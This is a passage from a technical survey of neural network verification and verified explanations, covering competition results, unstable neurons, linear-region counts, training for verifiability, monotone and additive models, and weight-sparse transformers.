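| Small image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
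| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on which queries people submitted. Almost a third were about sentence classifiers, and without these the figure falls to 91%. On the other hand, the organisers of the CIFAR-100 set removed queries that a simple method could prove. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of users' possible questions that are solvable.

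The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it. In some of these queries, only one pixel may change, so few of the network's 150,528 inputs vary.

The 3SAT queries use the same kind of construction as the proofs that verification is hard. Each network has one hidden layer and encodes a random formula with up to 100 variables. Four tools settled all 100 queries. Random formulas of this size are often easy for a good solver, so this result is consistent with the worst-case hardness results.

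The results for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, are harder to interpret. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The organisers had removed most queries with known counterexamples from this set, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose incorrect proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track, so its perfect score here is weak evidence that it can verify these networks.

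### Where solvers time out

Some of the hardest queries concern image classifiers that researchers trained specifically to be verifiable. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, tested six of these networks on 10,000 images each, checking whether any small change to an image's pixels could alter its classification. Each query had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (about 5%) timed out.

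Three of the comparisons show the effect of making a network wider. The permitted change is a fraction of the full brightness range.

| Images and permitted change | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

Extra width roughly doubled the timeouts in two cases but made no difference in the third. The networks in the second row had been trained to withstand larger changes, which may have made them easier to verify. They were also less accurate, at 57% to 58%, compared with 84% to 85% for those in the first row.

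For the 2026 competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these queries, including many that had timed out or taken more than 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, and no other tool settled more than 33.

Binarised networks were also difficult to verify. The three tested networks recognise traffic signs and have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, nearly all binary. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, but no tool proved any of the other nine within the 480-second limit. This agrees with the theory for wide binarised networks, which suggests that binary weights alone don't make verification easy.

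### How many neurons are unstable?

The competition results show which queries the tools settled, but not how many neurons were unstable in each. One set of queries does show that unstable neurons matter. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. For example, the following expression is always 0, whatever the weighted sum w is:

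```
w − max(0, w) + max(0, −w)
```

Adding it to a network does not change its output, but creates two neurons that switch where w = 0. If w changes sign within the permitted inputs, both neurons are unstable.

The 2026 set contained 120 queries about original and rewritten networks, and the two leading tools settled all of them. The simple tool, which does no splitting, found all 24 counterexamples but only 28 of the 96 proofs. On the malware classifiers, the same tool found 120 of the 121 proofs, so its bounds there were nearly always tight enough without splitting, regardless of any unstable neurons.

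On average, a small change to an input is enough to switch some neuron in a trained network. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) measured the distance from random inputs to the nearest region boundary in networks trained on handwritten digits. For a network with N neurons, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. With 192 neurons, this is about 0.002 to 0.008.

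If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may change by 0.01, the permitted inputs include every point within a distance of 0.01 of the original input. A typical query of this kind therefore has at least one unstable neuron. We can't tell from the measurement how many more there are.

### Trained networks have fewer regions than the bound allows

Hanin and Rolnick also counted the regions along straight lines through the input space. In the networks they trained, the count stayed close to the number of neurons instead of growing exponentially with depth. It fell slightly early in training and then rose again. The finished networks classified 95% to 98% of the test digits correctly.

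This is because a new region begins only where some neuron's weighted sum crosses 0. To create many regions, a neuron's sum must cross 0 repeatedly along the line, which requires steep slopes or carefully coordinated weights, as in the function t from the section on few inputs. When Hanin and Rolnick added small random errors to the weights of a similar network, most of its regions disappeared.

In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they extended the result to more dimensions. For random weights and d inputs, they proved that the average number of regions in a large enough cube is at most

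```
(T · N)^d / d!      per unit of volume
```

where T is a constant that depends on how steep the network's slopes are and how concentrated its biases are. The depth does not appear in the exponent. A rougher argument suggests about N^d / d! regions in the whole input space.

Hanin and Rolnick's experiments fit this estimate. For a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons (96 in total), the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, while the worst-case bound is about 148 million. When they trained such networks to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task for which extra regions are useful, the number of regions rose by only a small factor.

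The theorem applies to a trained network only if training keeps T small. Hanin and Rolnick observed this in experiments on small networks, measuring along lines and in two-dimensional slices of the input space, but did not prove it.

If the estimate held for ACAS Xu, each network would have about 300^5/5!, or 2 × 10^10, regions. If we solved a million linear programmes per second, we could check them all in under six hours. This is an extrapolation, but it shows how much depth contributes to the worst-case bound.

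Hanin and Rolnick's bound does not help when a network has many inputs, because the number of inputs, d, is still in the exponent. If a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound is 2^N regions, where N is the number of neurons. This is the same as the number of activation patterns. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 96 neurons, it is about 8 × 10^28.

### Newer measurements of linear regions

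*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) also estimates far fewer regions than the worst case. With 128 neurons per layer, going from two layers to four raised the estimate from about 4,400 to 7,060, while the theoretical bound rose from 6.6 × 10^7 to 4.4 × 10^15.

The number of linear regions also depends on training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which the number of regions dropped quite suddenly near the end of training, while the network became more robust to small malicious changes to its inputs. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compares four training methods on a simple task with two inputs, and an ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples had the most regions.

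Gaines and Bi (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all choices of weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width and depth. This bound is 10 for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for a digit classifier with 784 inputs. They also proved that one can get from any region to any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^H boundaries, where m is the width and H is the number of hidden layers.

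An algorithm moving from region to region therefore has a manageable number of choices at each step. But it may still have to visit every region to prove a requirement, and Gaines and Bi note that computing the complete arrangement is intractable for most networks.

### Are trained networks monotone by accident?

A network can be monotone even if nobody designed it to be. Some of the competition's queries test this for networks used in computer systems, such as those that estimate how many database entries match a request. For these networks, a query checks whether one input gives at least as large an estimate as another when it should. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 queries in this set, which also includes limits on prediction error.

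The opposite happened with a set called "monotonic ACAS Xu", which contains 50 queries about 31 networks. Four tools found a counterexample for every query. If the queries test monotonicity, as the name suggests, the ACAS Xu networks are not monotone in the ways tested.

The fast explanation algorithm for monotone networks needs monotonicity in every free feature over that feature's whole range. Even the positive results do not guarantee this, because they prove monotonicity only for selected inputs and ranges. Such a proof can justify using the algorithm only for a query whose free features stay within the range and direction it covers.

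### How far verified explanations reach

Software that finds subset-minimal sufficient reasons usually needs one verifier call per feature, so it becomes impractical on smaller problems than verification does. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) applied this method in *VERIX* to image classifiers and to a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. When a pixel must stay in the explanation, the verifier's counterexample also shows how the decision could change. They did not seek minimum-size reasons, because the known methods are often too slow for large networks with many inputs.

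In these explanations, the free features may change by at most a fixed amount ε, so the guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary sufficient reason.

De Palma and colleagues report that methods of this kind had been limited to networks with tens of neurons or few inputs. For a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, even finding one counterexample can be infeasible. If the verifier times out, the usual method must keep the feature being tested in the explanation, because the feature has not been proved irrelevant. For a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons and ε = 0.25, the resulting explanation for one handwritten digit covered a large part of the image.

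Their program, FaVeX, sorts the features into three groups:

- *invariants*, which the verifier has proved can vary together without changing the decision;
- *counterfactuals*, for which it has found a change that alters the decision;
- *unknowns*, for which it timed out.

When FaVeX tests the next feature, it also lets the features whose status is unknown vary. This gives it more inputs to search, so counterexamples are easier to find. In one example with nine features, the usual method returned features 6, 7 and 9, but it had found a counterexample only for feature 6 and had kept the other two because of timeouts. FaVeX found counterexamples for features 6, 8 and 9, and only 7 remained unknown.

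FaVeX also saves time by testing several features at once and by reusing splits from earlier verifier calls. De Palma and colleagues found counterfactuals this way in networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons. For the digit mentioned above, the counterfactual pixels covered only a small part of the image and pointed to a recognisable change of digit.

Fixing both the counterfactuals and the unknowns still guarantees that the decision stays the same when the rest of the input changes by up to ε, but the explanation is certain to be subset-minimal only if there are no unknowns. FaVeX therefore handles larger networks partly because its guarantee is weaker. The large networks in these experiments had also been trained to be easier to verify.

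### Does low-dimensional data help?

Photographs of real objects are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixels, and they may lie near a surface with few dimensions. Most queries are not restricted to this surface, which is the main obstacle to analysing an image network as easily as a network with few inputs.

In one set of competition queries, the networks recognise objects in a room, and the task is to determine whether a slight movement of the camera along or around one axis can change the classification. The real images from such a movement form a curve, with one point for each camera angle or distance. The query instead lets each of the 5,376 colour values vary independently between a minimum and a maximum.

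A proof for this box also covers the real images, because the box contains the curve, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces. The tools settled 99 of the 100 queries, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another option is to put a second network, called a generator, in front of the one we want to verify. The generator turns a few numbers into an image. In one set of competition queries, it produces images of a road with a vehicle ahead, using the distance to the vehicle and four other numbers. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million weights but only these five inputs. The two leading tools settled 20 of the 21 queries.

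This makes the number of inputs small, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. For example, if the generator cannot produce a vehicle in heavy rain, the proof does not cover that case. The generator's own neurons and layers also add regions.

Even a low-dimensional set of inputs can have too many regions to enumerate. If ten numbers were enough to describe realistic images of digits, Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for a classifier with 192 neurons would be about 192^10/10!, or 2 × 10^16 regions, before counting the generator's neurons.

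### Restricting a query to realistic inputs can make it harder

We can use a detector to recognise realistic inputs instead of generating them. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study explanation queries restricted to inputs the detector accepts. A set S is then a sufficient reason if every accepted input that agrees with x on S gets the same decision as x. This can make explanations shorter, because unrealistic completions no longer have to get the same decision.

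It can also make them much harder to find. Take a decision tree that tests only x1 and outputs its value, and let the detector be a neural network that accepts an input if

```
x1 = 1   or   F(x2, …, xn) is true
```

where F is any Boolean formula. We want to explain the tree's decision on an input with x1 = 1. The empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the detector accepts no input with x1 = 0, which means that F is unsatisfiable. Checking the reason is therefore coNP-hard, although it is trivial for the tree alone.

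Amir and colleagues prove more generally that explaining a model together with a detector of realistic inputs is at least as hard as answering the same kind of query about the detector. This holds for many kinds of explanation, including minimum sufficient reasons, minimum change and counting. They also note that recognising realistic inputs is often harder than the original classification, so the detector may have to be a large neural network even if the classifier is simple.

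Amir and colleagues show that a detector can be built into the classifier in polynomial time, which removes the need for a separate one, when both are decision trees or both are neural networks. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every pair of single neurons, even though single neurons are the easiest models to explain.

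## What does it cost to train a network that satisfies a restriction?

In published experiments, making a network easier to analyse lowers accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits and small tables of data, but by up to 19 percentage points on photographs. Developers can build a restriction into the network, for example by giving each feature its own subnetwork, so that the network belongs to a class that is easy to analyse whatever weights it learns. Or they can add a penalty during training that makes difficult cases rarer. A penalty can make typical queries thousands of times faster, but it doesn't guarantee that any given query will be fast.

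### ReLU networks with fewer unstable neurons

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that a verifier may have to consider 2^U combinations of cases when a network has U unstable neurons. Stabilising ten more neurons therefore divides the worst-case number of combinations by 1,024.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to have fewer unstable neurons. During training, they compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's weighted sum, and add this penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

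```
−tanh(1 + u · l)
```

If the bounds have the same sign, the neuron is stable and the penalty is close to its minimum of −1. For example, bounds of 1 and 4 give about −1, while bounds of −1 and 2 give 0.76. Using the number of unstable neurons as the penalty would not work, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so its gradient is almost always zero.

Xiao and colleagues first tried three simpler measures. They penalised the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them towards 0, and then deleted all weights below 0.001. They also removed ReLUs that rarely switch, replacing a neuron with 0 if fewer than 10% of the training images activated it, and with its weighted sum if fewer than 10% left it inactive.

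The table shows the effect of adding these measures one after another on handwritten digits, when each pixel may change by 0.1. "Proved" is the share of test images for which the verifier could show that no permitted change leads to a wrong answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Proved | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on weights | 99.00% | 82% | 22 s |
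| + deleting small weights | 98.99% | 89% | 12 s |
| + removing ReLUs | 98.94% | 92% | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94% | 0.5 s |

Adversarial training means training on images altered to mislead the network. The first row covers only 100 images, each with a time limit of one hour instead of two minutes. Even so, most of the speed-up came from removing weights, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

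The stability penalty reduced accuracy more on photographs. On CIFAR-10, with permitted changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, it raised the proved share from 7% to 20% but lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5%. For changes of up to 2/255, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 61.1%, and the proved share hardly changed. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier for these photographs may need more unstable neurons.

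### Stability depends on the query

The penalty uses bounds for one size of input change, so the neurons may become unstable under a larger one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, avoid computing bounds. For each training image, their method searches for a nearby image that changes the neurons' behaviour as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Because a neuron either switches or doesn't, the method measures the difference with a smooth substitute, the angle between a layer's weighted sums for the two images.

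They compared the two methods on a digit classifier with 1.9 million weights, trained for changes of 0.3. The network trained with Xiao and colleagues' penalty was 99.3% accurate, and the one trained with the new method was 99.0% accurate. Each query had a 120-second time limit.

| Permitted change | Stable neurons: penalty | Stable neurons: new method | Proved: penalty | Proved: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
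| 0.1 | 48% | 92% | 86% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 69% | 1.5% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that stabilising half the neurons can still leave far too many cases. Combining both methods raised the proved share for changes of 0.2 to 88.5% and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. On a smaller network with 160,000 weights, the combination raised the proved share for changes of 0.3 from 7% to 79%, but lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 95.4%.

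Certified training, another family of methods, computes bounds on the outputs during training and minimises the worst-case error these bounds allow. Training for verifiability has improved since 2018. The CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section reached accuracies of at least 84% for changes of 2/255 and 57% for 8/255, compared with 61% and 40% for Xiao and colleagues' networks. These accuracies are still substantially lower than those of ordinary networks, which classify more than 95% of these photographs correctly.

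None of these methods puts a network in a provably easy class. Verification would be fixed-parameter tractable if every query had at most k unstable neurons, but the training methods only make unstable neurons rarer near the training images. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) therefore defines a stable neuron relative to a given query. If an explanation query lets the free pixels take any value from black to white, neurons that are stable under small changes may switch, so the training helps mainly when free features can change only slightly.

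### Binarised networks with low thresholds

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, trained binarised networks with a penalty for every neuron threshold above 5. A low threshold helps a solver because a few known inputs are often enough to determine the neuron's output.

Jia and Rinard also set many weights to 0, and found that verification time depends on where the zeros are. An earlier method made 81% of the weights in a digit classifier 0, but only 16% of those in the first layer, and verifying an image took 756 seconds on average. They instead gave each weight a separate switch that training can turn off. This made 84% of the weights 0, spread evenly over the layers, and cut the average time to 0.002 seconds. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 97.4%.

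Larger networks needed the threshold penalty as well. The table compares networks trained without this penalty to networks trained with its strongest setting. The permitted changes were 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for photographs, and each solver run was limited to one hour.

| | Digits, no penalty | Digits, penalty | Photographs, no penalty | Photographs, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average threshold | 148 | 2.7 | 124 | 2.1 |
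| Average solving time | 2,443 s | 0.005 s | 206 s | 0.009 s |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 96.3% | 53.9% | 35.2% |
| Accuracy under attack | 89.2% | 87.8% | 15.3% | 24.7% |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on digits and almost 19 on photographs. Part of the loss on photographs was a trade-off for robustness, since the network with low thresholds withstood attacks better.

Jia and Rinard also compared their binarised networks with Xiao and colleagues' ReLU networks of the same architecture. Each cell below gives the accuracy, proved share and average total time per image for the smaller of two architectures.

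| Images and permitted change | Binarised | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 97.4%, 89%, 0.02 s | 98.7%, 94%, 5 s |
| Digits, 0.3 | 94.3%, 66%, 0.01 s | 97.3%, 81%, 7 s |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 46.6%, 26%, 0.03 s | 61.1%, 46%, 66 s |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 37.8%, 19%, 0.03 s | 40.5%, 20%, 61 s |

The binarised networks were hundreds to thousands of times faster to verify, and none of their queries timed out. They were less accurate in every comparison, by 1 to 15 points.

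The algorithms for binarised networks are provably efficient only if the first layer is narrow, so low thresholds alone are not enough. In Jia and Rinard's larger digit classifier, the first layer has 32 neurons for each of the 784 pixel positions, or 25,088 neurons. Even if each counter needs only eight values, the bound on the number of states is 8^25,088, or about 10^22,657. The solver is fast because it rarely explores more than a tiny part of this space.

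More recent progress has come from solvers rather than training. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* reports checkable proofs for 99% of a set of robustness queries, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. It also reports a ninefold speed-up over earlier certified methods. The certified share rose from 4% to 86% for queries that approximately count the inputs that break a requirement. Checking the proofs also uncovered a bug in the solver.

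### Monotone and convex networks

With monotone networks, developers can build in a property that guarantees fast answers to some queries, most simply by making all weights non-negative.

With ReLU, this method rules out too much, because it also makes the network convex. Suppose a lender rates income from 0 to 10 but ignores income above 5. Income then contributes min(income, 5) to the score. This function is monotone but not convex, because it rises and then levels off, so no ReLU network with non-negative weights can compute it. For the same reason, a convex network can't represent diminishing returns in any feature.

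Older designs solved this problem with bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, describe two drawbacks. These functions become almost flat for large inputs, which slows training, and they bound the network's output, so it cannot continue a rising trend beyond the training data.

Sartor and colleagues instead alternate layers of ReLU with layers of its mirror image, −max(0, −z), which equals min(0, z). The mirror image never decreases either, but it bends the other way. The lender's rule becomes

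```
5 + min(0, income − 5)
```

They prove that three hidden layers of this kind, with non-negative weights, can match any monotone function at any finite number of points. Ordinary ReLU layers with only non-positive weights are just as expressive, because the reversals in successive layers cancel out. An earlier design by Runje and Shankaranarayana uses the absolute values of the weights and three kinds of activation function. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), this design adds no trainable parameters.

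If the true relationship is monotone, a large enough network built with these constructions can therefore still express it. Any loss of accuracy must come from data that do not follow a monotone rule, or from harder training. Sartor and colleagues report that their networks compare favourably with traditional monotone ones, but this does not show how they compare with unrestricted networks. The networks are also no longer convex, so solving one linear programme no longer answers verification queries over regions other than boxes.

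A softer alternative is to train an ordinary network with a penalty wherever its output falls as a feature rises. The network can still learn other shapes, but training applies the penalty only at sampled inputs. The output may still fall as a feature rises elsewhere, so two evaluations are no longer enough to prove that a reason is sufficient.

### What additive models give up

An additive model restricts which features can interact. Refaeli and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction by comparing models with no interactions, with pairwise interactions only within small groups, and with interactions between all pairs of features.

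| Dataset | Test cases | No interactions | Small groups | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 4,128 | 86.2% | 87.8% | 88.9% |
| COMPAS | 1,056 | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.4% |
| Heart Disease | 61 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% |

Only the differences on California Housing are clearly larger than chance would produce. Finding a smallest reason took 1 to 6 seconds on average for the models without interactions, compared with 40 to 183 seconds for the models with small groups.

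On the Bike Sharing dataset, Refaeli and colleagues also allowed larger groups and higher-order interactions. Accuracy rose from 91.63% at order 2 to 91.80% at order 3, a gain of about six of the 3,476 test cases, and to 92.95% at order 4, a gain of about 40 more. The order-4 model was also more accurate than the model with all pairs, which reached 92.32%. However, the algorithm could produce guaranteed explanations for only 32% of the order-4 model's decisions.

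These comparisons leave out unrestricted networks. Refaeli and colleagues included them in a smaller experiment. They trained an unrestricted network, detected its strongest interactions and then built an additive model with only those. The unrestricted network's accuracy was 75.3% on the Diabetes dataset and 86.9% on Heart Disease, compared with 72.7% and 83.6% for the additive models. The differences amount to four of the 154 test patients for Diabetes and two of the 61 for Heart Disease. The detected interactions formed groups of only three or four features, and the algorithm explained every decision, taking about a minute on average. This suggests that small groups can arise from the data without anyone imposing them, at least for datasets with 8 and 13 features.

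*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. Its model replaces subnetworks with linear and cubic splines, and multiplies the splines of two features to represent their interaction. On a benchmark of 300 tabular datasets, the model ranked 11th of 29 at regression and 7th of 32 at classification. On average, it did slightly better than an ordinary fully connected network.

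Additive structure may even help with unfamiliar inputs. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut regions out of the training data and tested their model on those regions. It lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading program that combines many decision trees, on 18 of 22 datasets. The average advantage was 0.25 in R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, but two datasets account for more than half of it.

However, these rankings are for a model in which all pairs of features interact, and minimum sufficient reasons are as hard to find for such models as for unrestricted networks. They are easy to find for the version without interactions, but that version did worse on every dataset tested.

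*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed published comparisons on real data. Neural networks tended to perform better when there were many data points or many features, though their advantage had shrunk over time. For many applications the difference was modest. Using an additive model therefore seems to sacrifice little predictive performance on the kind of data in the lending examples, but it is unsuitable for classifying images, where it would have to add up separate contributions from 784 pixels.

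### Language models with few connections

Language models are too large for most of these methods, but researchers have trained small ones in which most weights are exactly 0. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests whether this sparsity makes the models' circuits smaller. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its performance on the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

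At a given size, a sparser model is less capable. The factor of 16 does not reflect this loss, because the comparison used sparse and dense models that predicted text about equally well. Making sparse models larger reduces the loss, but the OpenAI researchers found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Llama 3.1 8B, the small language model in the previous section, has hundreds of times as many.

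They also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, linear maps that translate between the two models' internal values, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicted text well. An explanation found in the sparse model applies to the dense one only as far as the translation is accurate.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable individual role, far more than in dense models. The weights that are 0 need no explanation. Sparsity makes a model easier for people to study, but it provides no guarantee about the model's behaviour on all inputs.

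This kind of sparsity meets none of the conditions for a polynomial-time algorithm described so far. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification remains hard even if every neuron has at most two nonzero input weights. Low treewidth would help with some queries, but a network with few connections per neuron can still have high treewidth, as the pixel grid in the section on feature interactions showed. A transformer's attention layers also combine information from different tokens, so even distant parts of a text can interact.

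Smaller circuits shorten an exhaustive search. In a network of 1,000 neurons, finding a two-neuron circuit for one input would take about 500,000 runs, compared with about 10^60 for a 32-neuron circuit. But the exponent in the number of runs grows with the size of the circuit, which is probably unavoidable in general, for the reasons given in the section on small circuits. The OpenAI researchers instead found their circuits by pruning, which is practical but does not prove that a circuit is the smallest possible or that it works on every input.
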